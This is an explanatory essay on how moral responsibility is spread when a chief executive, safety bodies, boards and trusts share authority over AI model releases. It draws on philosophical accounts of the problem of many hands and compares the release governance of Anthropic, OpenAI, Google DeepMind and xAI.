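# Diffused responsibility when decision authority over an AI company is shared

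## What responsibility means when several bodies share a decision

Leading AI companies divide authority over their riskiest decisions, such as whether to release a new model, among several people and bodies. A chief executive, a safety officer, an internal committee, a board of directors and, in some companies, a trust may each have a say. Companies do this so that no one person can make a reckless decision alone. But it may also make it unclear who is responsible if they all allow the release of a dangerous model, since each can truthfully say that the others took part in the decision too.

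Suppose a company can release a model only if its chief executive, its safety committee and its board all approve. The board has seven directors and decides by majority vote. A trust has no vote on releases, but it can replace four of the directors, which is a majority. The company releases a model that then helps criminals shut down hospital computers. The chief executive and the safety committee had both approved the release, and the committee had relied on a test report with no section on attacks of this kind. All seven directors had voted for it. The trustees had heard that a release was coming and had replaced no directors. People made all of these choices, so this problem is different from the gap in responsibility that arises when a machine does something nobody could have predicted.

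### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. The problem also arises outside government, and Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies it to an oil spill and a banking crisis.

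Holding the person at the top responsible is the quickest answer, but it can be unfair, because that person may have had no way to prevent the harm. Leaders also often offer this answer themselves, which is a reason to be wary of it. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) points out that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little, at least in politics, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for anyone else who contributed. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, did resign when the company's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015. But according to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, he accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing, and it is hard to say what he was accepting responsibility for. In the hypothetical company, it isn't even clear who the top person is. The chief executive runs the company but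 could not have released the model without two other approvals, and the trustees could have changed the majority of the board but do not run anything.

The opposite answer is that everyone is responsible together, or that the organisation is responsible and its members are not. Something like this came out of the inquiry into the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The investigators' report, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*, found everyone in management at fault, from the directors to the junior superintendents. The judge who led the inquiry apparently thought this was not enough, because he also singled out three people for special blame. All three were crew members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck*, yet the report placed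 the underlying faults higher up in the company. At least in the newspaper's account, then, the inquiry blamed crew members individually but management only collectively.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 went further and deliberately declined to blame individuals. Thompson complains that the commissioners described failures of management in sentences like "information was not shared", which don't tell the reader which office failed to share it. The deeper objection is that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. A director who spent a month arguing against the release would be judged the same as the executive who pushed for it. Most people would judge the two differently, and so does Thompson, who holds that someone who protests and fights a policy is less responsible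 than someone who promoted it (Dobel 1988, *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's book on political ethics). The organisation can still be fined, but it is a mistake to hold only the organisation responsible.

Thompson's own proposal is to assess each person's responsibility separately. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying this test is mostly a matter of deciding when to accept the excuses associated with each condition.

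Dobel quotes Thompson's description of the causal condition as "deliberately weak". A person meets it if the outcome would not have happened but for something that person did or failed to do. Meeting it only makes the person a contributor, who need not be the main cause or responsible for all of the harm. In the hypothetical company, the chief executive and the safety committee both meet the condition, because the release could not have happened without either. The trustees probably meet it too, provided that they had time to replace four directors with people who would have voted no, which is quite a large assumption.

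A person can deny having caused an outcome by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Inside organisations this is often true, since one office-holder can usually take another's place. But Thompson argues that the excuse would leave nobody responsible, since if it clears one person because a second would have acted, it also clears the second because a third would have. The causal test therefore needs widening, so that an act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other act been sufficient to bring about the outcome. None of the seven directors was pivotal, meaning that none could have changed the outcome by choosing differently, because a single no would have left the vote at six to one. Under the wider test, each yes vote still counts as a cause, because it would have been necessary if three of the others had been absent. It is harder to say how much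 responsibility each director then carries, or whether a vote can produce a responsibility void, a bad group outcome for which no individual member can fairly be held responsible. Some philosophers, including van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, use the phrase "problem of many hands" only for such a void, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*.

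Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson considers executives negligent even if they did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake, so long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when a drilling crew has strong incentives to finish fast. The safety committee in the hypothetical company did not know that the model could help attack hospitals. But if its members knew that the company had fixed the launch date before testing began, they had good reason to ask what the testers had skipped.

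Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Bad options do not remove responsibility, but they change what a fair critic should compare the decision with. A fair critic should also ask who made the options bad. Abe Beame, as mayor of New York, had to take harsh measures in a fiscal crisis, and Thompson does not really blame him for those. But Beame had earlier been the city's budget director and its controller, and Dobel reports Thompson's view that he carried a great share of the blame for the accounting practices that brought the crisis on. A chief executive who says that competitors forced a release is in a similar position if she had promised customers the date a year before.

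Whether someone is responsible also depends on how one describes the outcome. Perhaps nobody caused all the damage from an oil spill, but a particular manager plainly failed to take the usual precautions at the well. Similarly, nobody at the company can be responsible for all of "the attacks on the hospitals", but someone can be responsible for "approving the release without asking which tests were missing". Thompson admits that this approach has limits, since all the individual faults in a great disaster, taken together, may still seem small compared with the harm. Asking about each person doesn't fully solve the problem of many hands, but it leaves much less responsibility unassigned than either of the quick answers.

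### Deciding, answering, blame and liability

So far "responsible" has meant morally responsible. People at companies use the word more loosely. A chief executive who says "I am responsible for releases" could mean that deciding on releases is part of the job, that they must answer questions about a decision afterwards, that they deserve blame if it was a bad one, or that a court could penalise them or order compensation. Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish much the same four senses, treating the first as a forward-looking duty and the others (accountability, blameworthiness and liability) as backward-looking.

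Answerability most needs a definition because it is the easiest to fake. The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Answerability here means that whole relationship. The forum can be a superior, or it can be a court or a professional association with no authority to give the actor orders. Consequences may be as mild as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. They need not be imposed, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

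Under this definition, a company that publishes a long safety report with each model is being transparent, which Bovens treats as only a precondition of accountability, because no particular forum has to read the report, question anyone or act on it. In the hypothetical company, the safety committee is a good forum before a release, since it can question the chief executive and refuse its approval, and Bovens counts a veto among the consequences a forum can impose. If the release goes badly, the committee is poorly placed to judge the chief executive, because its members approved the model and would also be judging themselves. The directors have the same problem. The trustees did not vote on the release and could replace four of the directors, so the trust is a better forum for holding the board to account, but nothing in the arrangement obliges the trustees to explain their own inaction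 to anyone.

A British case shows how separate the four things can be. A 2004 act required every local council with children's services to appoint a director for them. The New Law Journal's *Employment* (2011) notes that the policy was to identify one individual with ultimate responsibility and accountability. Sharon Shoesmith was that individual in the London borough of Haringey. In August 2007 a 17-month-old boy, known in the press as Baby P, died while under a protection plan set up by Haringey's social services. A criminal court convicted his mother and two men over the death, and the end of the trial in November 2008 brought what *Sharon Shoesmith wins her appeal* (Obiter J, 2011) calls a "media hue and cry". The government minister in charge appointed a replacement for Shoesmith, who lost her job in December.

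Shoesmith held the job, but the people who were criminally liable had no place in the council's chain of authority. She suffered the consequences that usually follow blame, though no one had established that she deserved blame. In *Shoesmith v Ofsted & Others* (2011), the Court of Appeal expressly declined to say whether she was blameworthy. It considered only whether the procedure had been fair, and found that it had not, because she had been denied the chance to answer. Accountability requires the accountable person to explain what happened, as Anna Thomas summarises the reasoning in *In Shoesmith's shadow*, so Shoesmith's special accountability was a reason to give her a hearing, not to skip it. One of the judges remarked that accountability is "not synonymous" with "heads must roll". By 2014 the legal position had turned around, and ObiterJ (2014), in *Sharon Shoesmith*, discussed reports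 that she would receive compensation. Parliament had put one name on the job, which is the usual remedy for the problem of many hands, but that did not by itself ensure that she would be heard before she was dismissed.

### Four ways to share authority

The excuses each body can offer depend a good deal on how the bodies share the decision. The hypothetical company shares decisions in four ways at once, as many real companies do.

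Any four of the board's seven directors can approve the release by vote. This is the arrangement where a person can most easily take part in a decision without being pivotal, and where "it would have passed anyway" is most likely to be true.

The rule is different between the chief executive, the committee and the board. Each holds a required approval, meaning that the release cannot go ahead without it, so each has a veto. The excuse that "someone else would have done it" is generally false here, because nobody else can give the committee's consent. (A chief executive might still say, sometimes correctly, that the board would have found a more obliging successor.) On the causal test, three required approvals give three contributors instead of one, and none can use the other two as an excuse. If responsibility still gets lost between them, that must be because people inspect less carefully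 when they know others are inspecting, or because outsiders cannot see who knew what. Both are questions of fact. The chief executive might also override the committee, which means proceeding despite its objection or without its approval, but it is usually easy to tell who made an override.

The committee delegated testing of the model to staff and relied on what they wrote. Someone who delegates a task normally keeps the right to give instructions and to take the task back, so in principle the delegator remains answerable for the choice of people and the orders they were given. In practice, delegation lets each side blame the other. When Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen in America, testified before Congress about the emissions cheating, he attributed it to a couple of software engineers. LSE's *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (2021) contrasts that testimony with a later *New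 York Times* investigation, which found that the engineers had sought approval from top management from the start.

The trust's position is closest to a power to intervene, which is a right to stop a decision that otherwise goes ahead. The trustees cannot stop a release themselves. They can only change who sits on the board and hope that the new directors vote differently. But as with a power to intervene, the release goes ahead if they do nothing. A body whose approval is required has to act before the model can be released, and its action normally leaves a dated record. The release needed no action from the trustees, so an investigator who wanted to hold them responsible would have to show what they knew, when they knew it, and that they could have replaced four directors in time. The trustees could reply to each point that nobody had asked them to decide anything.

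## Who decides on a model release at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the release normally goes ahead unless someone with the power to stop it does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can decide alone or delegate the decision. At Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, internal councils review the most dangerous models, but the rules it published in 2025 left open which council had to approve one.

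Other bodies also influence release decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and they elect a majority of its directors. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses the risks of models and recommends safeguards. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The table shows how the published rules divide the work. The Anthropic and OpenAI columns describe late 2026, while the Google DeepMind column is based on what the company published in 2025.

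| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Staff experts who draft a Risk Report (not named) | Staff who send test results to the SAG (not named) | Research and product teams (not named) |
| Advises | Other staff, and usually outside experts (not named) | SAG (the rules name no members) | AGI Safety Council (leader named: Shane Legg) |
| Decides | Chief executive (named) and Responsible Scaling Officer (the policy gives no name; Jared Kaplan took the post in 2024) | Chief executive (named) or a delegate (not named) | An "appropriate" governance body (the rules do not specify which) |
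| Must approve | Normally nobody else; the board and the LTBT (both named) if the case for release leans heavily on what rivals are doing | Possibly the SSC, depending on the terms of a contract | The same governance body, once a model reaches a danger threshold |
| May intervene | The board; the LTBT, by replacing directors | SSC (chair named: Zico Kolter); the board | Google's chief executive (named: Sundar Pichai) |
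| Can remove the decider | The board can remove the chief executive; the policy has no rule for the officer | The company's board, whose members the Foundation's board appoints | Google's management, with Alphabet's board above it |

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Staff experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any releases that depend on it. Ordinarily, they inform the board and the LTBT only after making the decision, and send them the report and the staff criticisms with it.

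Presumably those two people must agree, which would give each of them a veto. The officer's listed duties include approving decisions to develop or release models, which supports that reading. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them. If the chief executive can remove the officer, one who withholds approval may not keep the post for long. The policy doesn't name the officer, but in October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would take over the role from Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer. Both are co-founders, and a co-founder is probably harder to dismiss than another employee, though perhaps also less inclined to oppose the chief executive.

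Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for each new model, so approving a report is also separate from approving a release. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model. But the approval procedure covers only Risk Reports. For a release between reports, the officer's general duty to approve such decisions applies, and the policy gives the chief executive no particular task. The chief executive surely decides in practice, as head of the company, but an investigator could not establish that from the policy.

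Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its own models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose the danger anyway. This is the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", made in advance and on behalf of a whole company. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer. The trustees must therefore approve the release when Anthropic would be releasing something it considers dangerous in absolute terms, and they cannot claim that nobody asked them to decide.

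The value of requiring extra approvals when the marginal risk argument plays a major role depends on who judges whether it did. The policy doesn't assign that judgement to anyone in particular, but it does give the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". On that basis, the officer, who is one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final, also determines whether anyone else gets a veto. Elsewhere, the policy requires an external review if the public version of a report on highly capable models leaves out too much for outsiders to judge the risk, and any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can declare that it does. Anthropic did not give all four the same power to trigger the approvals for marginal risk.

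The threshold for extra approval is also fairly high. If Anthropic bases its decision only partly on marginal risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment, but it needs no extra approval. Two people could therefore still approve a report that discusses competitors at length.

The policy also leaves the timing of approval unclear. A Risk Report covers the models already public on a given date, which can be up to 30 days before the report comes out. The policy refers to "a decision to move forward", which suggests that Anthropic should get the approvals before a release, but no rule expressly requires this. If the board approved a report and the trustees refused, the report would lack a required approval. The policy has no provision for withdrawing a model that customers are already using, so it is much less clear what would happen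 to the model. The policy also has no rule for a tied board vote or a split among the trustees, so the answer would have to come from the company's charter and bylaws or from the trust agreement.

The board's approval is also less independent of management than the trust's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock market listing, lists Dario Amodei as a director and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as chair of the board. The policy does not require directors to step aside, so a chief executive who had approved a report could vote on it again as a director. Of the people who must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, only the trustees are sure to be outsiders.

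The trustees also gained some lesser powers in April 2026. They can ask for an external review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief them regularly. But Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and trustees, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have usually made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish external reviews before the board and trustees consider a report, and may later require this.

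All of these powers come from a policy that the trustees do not control. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". Because the board only has to consult the trustees, it could vote to abolish their veto over marginal risk without their consent. The trustees' protection against this is their power to replace the directors who would vote for it.

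The LTBT's power comes from its Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Class T stock has no vote on ordinary stockholder matters and no claim on profits. The seven co-founders will together control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic is creating five classes of common stock, and Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one is for sale. Buyers of that class get one vote per share, but they could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together.

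Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the majority of the board and the founders choose the rest. On paper, this puts the trust in charge of the board and, through it, the chief executive. But after a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely and concludes that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees will hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees' control over the board lasts only while the founders or the employees accept it. That matters for answerability, because a large body of employees voting as stockholders could hardly be called to explain a decision as a board or a chief executive could.

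It is also uncertain who can rewrite the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to do so as of October 2023. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change, as could the trustees and the directors until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees. Those terms are three years old, and the new share classes change who the stockholders are. If a general stockholder vote still counts as the stockholders' consent, the founders can now give or refuse that consent by themselves, but their 50.1% would not be the supermajority needed to act without the trustees.

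At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the release decisions. They answer to the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust only through the directors, whom the trust makes accountable to the trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company created the trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so it may legally weigh the public interest against profit. But that legal form makes directors accountable only to stockholders, and the company wanted them to be accountable to someone else as well.

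### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the nonprofit's safety committee can stop that decision from taking effect. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the chief executive makes all final decisions, but a Stanford law professor interviewed for Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) said that the committee would have the right to halt releases.

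Staff first run automated tests on a model and send the results to the SAG. The group judges whether the model has reached "High" capability, which would make existing dangers significantly worse, or "Critical" capability, which would create a new kind of danger. If the model has reached either level, the group also gets a report on safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

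OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. OpenAI states in its Preparedness Framework that the group cannot "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. A member who wants another term therefore depends on the leadership whose plans they are assessing. The group does decide by itself whether a borderline model falls under the framework. This power is significant because a model outside the framework needs no safeguards report and no recommendation.

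Leadership's listed responsibilities include accepting any risks that remain after safeguards and making the "go/no-go" decision. That comes close to making Altman a named decision-maker, the one identified person who makes a decision and must answer for it. But he can designate someone else, and the framework does not oblige OpenAI to publish the delegate's name. OpenAI does promise to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so people inside the company could find out that leadership had overridden the group. Outsiders would learn less, because the framework's list of what OpenAI will publish about a major release includes the reasons for the decision but not the SAG's recommendation or the identity of whoever decided.

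Under the framework, the SSC has a supervisory role, with "visibility" into the process and the power to review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision. A release goes ahead if neither the committee nor the board intervenes.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI puts the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in a stronger position by letting it require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A chief executive therefore could not contest a halt by pointing out that the model had passed its tests. The two sides signed the memorandum in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the Foundation.

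The parties went further elsewhere in the memorandum, agreeing that the company and the Foundation would sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Read literally, this means that no release that raises safety questions could go ahead until the committee approved it. But the right was also supposed to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the framework from that period provides only for review and possible reversal, with no step at which the committee approves a release. The phrase probably means that the committee has approval "in effect" because it can stop anything. The contract would settle the question, and the company had to give a copy to the attorney general.

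Under the framework and the memorandum, the chief executive or a delegate decides on a release, but the SSC can make the final decision if it chooses to. If the committee says nothing, the release goes ahead on the chief executive's authority, unless the contract requires the committee's approval first. Requiring approval makes it easier to establish responsibility afterwards, because an approval, unlike silence, normally leaves a dated record.

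The restructuring also made it unclear which board can reverse a decision. The framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, gives that power to "the Board", but the Foundation and the company have had separate boards since October 2025. The framework describes the SSC as a committee of "the Board", and the SSC now belongs to the Foundation, which suggests that the Foundation's board holds the power. But the company's board oversees the chief executive from day to day. Neither the framework nor the memorandum covers a case in which the company's board supports a release and the Foundation's board opposes it. The Foundation's board would probably win, because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but the model could be released before that happened.

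Such a conflict is not very likely, because many of the same people can sit on both boards. The chair of the SSC is an exception. Zico Kolter, who held that post at the time of the restructuring, sits only on the Foundation's board, though he may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its members. California required that, within a year, at least one more of the Foundation's existing directors not sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the same minimum of two directors, including the chair, who sit only on the Foundation's board. All the others may serve on both. A Foundation director who questioned the company's board about a bad release could therefore be questioning a decision they had supported as a member of that board.

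California tried to deal with this by regulating what the directors may consider. Those who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties from outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of the 20 concessions that California and Delaware secured. It prevents a director from defending a reckless release by saying that the stockholders' returns required it, but it doesn't help identify which director was responsible.

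The Foundation can change the SSC's authority. It must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general to agree. The memorandum refers to halting "the release of models or AI systems" but contains no explicit power to halt a training run or the use of a model by OpenAI's own staff. The committee could perhaps halt either as a safety measure, since it oversees development as well as release, but the text does not settle this.

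In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice on frontier AI. It does little to clarify who decides. OpenAI writes that a model "may be approved" for development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but doesn't say by whom. For details of who governs a release, OpenAI refers readers back to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*.

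It also involves the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's most advanced models in the European Union. Its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" there, but it is not clear whether they could refuse a release in Europe that the chief executive had approved. Material changes to the governance framework go to the Irish directors and to the SSC, again "for oversight". OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the framework, but nobody is expressly responsible for final approval, even though the relevant part is headed "Update and approval process".

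OpenAI differs most from Anthropic in how it treats the argument about rivals. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. These conditions apply to "we", meaning the company, and no additional person or body has to agree. Under the general rule, the chief executive or a delegate would again decide. At Anthropic, a decision in which the same argument played a major role would need approval from the board and the trustees.

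According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, but it was still using the old framework to classify the model. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which added reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and from there to release. Extra reviews would not change who decides unless OpenAI also changed the rule that leadership makes all final decisions.

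It has also become harder to tell who supplies the SAG with evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, the SAG's formal position is unchanged, but the staff behind its assessments have moved elsewhere in the company.

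### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has no trust or nonprofit above it. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. Its main policy on severe risks is the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists the framework among nine company policies that set capability thresholds, the levels at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra protection.

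In the February 2025 version of the framework, a model that had reached a threshold could not go on general release until "the appropriate corporate governance body" found the argument for its safety adequate. Requiring this approval is stricter than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the SAG only gives advice. But the framework did not specify which body was appropriate. Its examples were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, joined by "and/or". Under that wording, one council could approve a model alone, or all of them could be required to agree. The framework also had no rule for disagreements between councils. Google DeepMind has since revised it, so the list of councils may have changed.

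In 2025, Google DeepMind identified Shane Legg, a co-founder, as the leader of its AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led its work on responsibility, as co-chairs of its Responsibility and Safety Council. Their names don't show who voted to approve a particular model, or whether the council voted at all. A council of executives can also spread responsibility that a single executive would have to bear alone. If Hassabis wanted a release and a council approved it, each could say that the other had supported it.

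The framework assigned no step in a release to Hassabis, Pichai or Alphabet's board. Under the ordinary chain of command in a large company, Hassabis and Pichai could presumably stop a launch at any time, and the board could replace Pichai. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can choose the whole board because they have long held a majority of the stockholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Anthropic's founders will have a similar share of the general votes, but they cannot elect the majority of directors that the LTBT controls.

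The position is simpler still at xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, because Elon Musk controls SpaceX. METR observes that xAI's safety policy, unlike most others, relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. Somebody still has to decide what to do about a benchmark result, and at xAI that person is Musk or someone he can overrule. It is therefore much easier to identify who could have prevented a bad release than at Anthropic or OpenAI, but this does not make that person answerable, because the directors who would have to question Musk need his votes to keep their seats.

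## How responsibility for a group decision divides among its members

Directors who vote for a bad release can often say, truthfully, that it would have passed without them. This is a complete excuse under the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well for close votes. If a seven-member board approves a release 4–3, any of the four directors in the majority could have stopped it by voting no, so all four votes are causes. If the vote is 5–2, 6–1 or 7–0, no director could have stopped the release by switching sides alone, so none of the votes is a cause under the test.

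Excusing members whose individual votes did not change the outcome gives the wrong result. It excuses everyone on a unanimous board and no one in a bare majority, although the unanimous board gave the bad release more support. Chockler and Halpern note in *Responsibility and Blame* that people do call the cause of a lopsided result "diffuse", but the seven members who voted yes still caused the release together.

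Legal theorists avoid this result with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which Braham and van Hees (2009) adopt for group decisions in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the outcome. Any four of the seven yes votes are enough to approve the release, but three are not. Every yes vote belongs to some set of four, so at 7–0 all seven are causes. A no vote is never a cause of the release, because no set of votes needs it to reach four yeses. Thompson's widened causal test gives the same result.

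Braham and van Hees hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person helped cause it, chose freely, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees 2018) explains that this means an opportunity to act differently, even if doing so would not have changed the outcome. A director on a unanimous board could not have prevented the release but could have voted no and thereby avoided contributing to it. This seems the right reply to "it would have passed without me". That may be true, but the complaint is about what the director did.

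### How much responsibility each voter carries

The NESS test treats the seventh of seven yes votes the same as a vote that decided the matter. Many people would want to distinguish them, and the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a way to do so. They define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that person pivotal. For someone who is already pivotal, k is 0 and the degree is 1. Someone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

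If all seven directors vote yes, three of them would have to switch, making the vote 4–3, before any of the other four became pivotal. Each director's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(3 + 1), or 1/4.

| Vote for release | Other directors who must switch (k) | Degree of each yes voter | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5–2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 6–1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
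| 7–0 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.75 |

If y people vote yes and a proposal needs q votes to pass, each yes voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/(y − q + 1). This degree can be small in a large group. If 1,001 people vote yes unanimously under majority rule, each has a degree of 1/501.

The degrees are not shares of a fixed total, as the last column shows, so nobody could use them directly to divide a fine among the directors. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the same theory, warns that they do not behave like probabilities even though they lie between 0 and 1.

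Degrees of responsibility also give strange results as a measure of fault. Suppose four directors favour the release and three oppose it, but the three see that they have lost and vote yes so that the board can present a united front. Each of the original four then has a degree of 1/4 instead of 1. Their own votes are the same either way, so it is hard to believe that they are less blameworthy because their opponents gave up.

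Chockler and Halpern say that their definition of responsibility deliberately leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter morally. They write that President Truman was unquestionably partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly would require looking at what else he could have done. The number their definition assigns to each cause measures how critical that cause was, as Chockler (2016) describes it in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*.

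Engineers also have a use for such a measure, and they prefer a low score. If any one of three components can do a job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of two. A company that gives a decision to a board similarly wants to avoid depending entirely on one person's judgement. But the redundancy that protects the company from one reckless director also lowers every director's degree of responsibility.

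### Required approvals

Unlike counted votes, required approvals do not dilute responsibility on this measure. If a release needed the approval of the chief executive, the safety committee and the board, any of the three could have stopped it, so each is pivotal and has a degree of 1. Adding more required approvals would not change this, because each new body would also have a veto and the others would keep theirs.

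Many companies combine the two, and the dilution then occurs within each body. If the hypothetical board approves the release unanimously, the board as a whole has a degree of responsibility of 1, but each director has a degree of only 1/4. The chief executive, who approves alone, has a degree of 1. The same would happen at Anthropic when its argument for a release relies heavily on what rivals are doing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would each have a degree of 1, assuming that they must agree. Each of the five LTBT trustees would have a degree of 1/3 if they decided by majority and all voted in favour.

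A board could avoid the dilution by requiring unanimity. Every yes vote would then be pivotal, and all seven directors would have a degree of responsibility of 1. But one stubborn or mistaken director could block any release, which is a serious drawback for a rule meant to keep directors from excusing themselves.

Required approvals dilute responsibility for refusing a release, but not for approving one. If one body refuses, it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for stopping the release. If two refuse, the release would fail even if one of them changed its mind, so each has a degree of 1/2. If j bodies refuse, each has a degree of 1/j. A cautious company might welcome this, because each body that approves a dangerous model has a degree of 1 for its release, while bodies that block a harmless one together share the responsibility.

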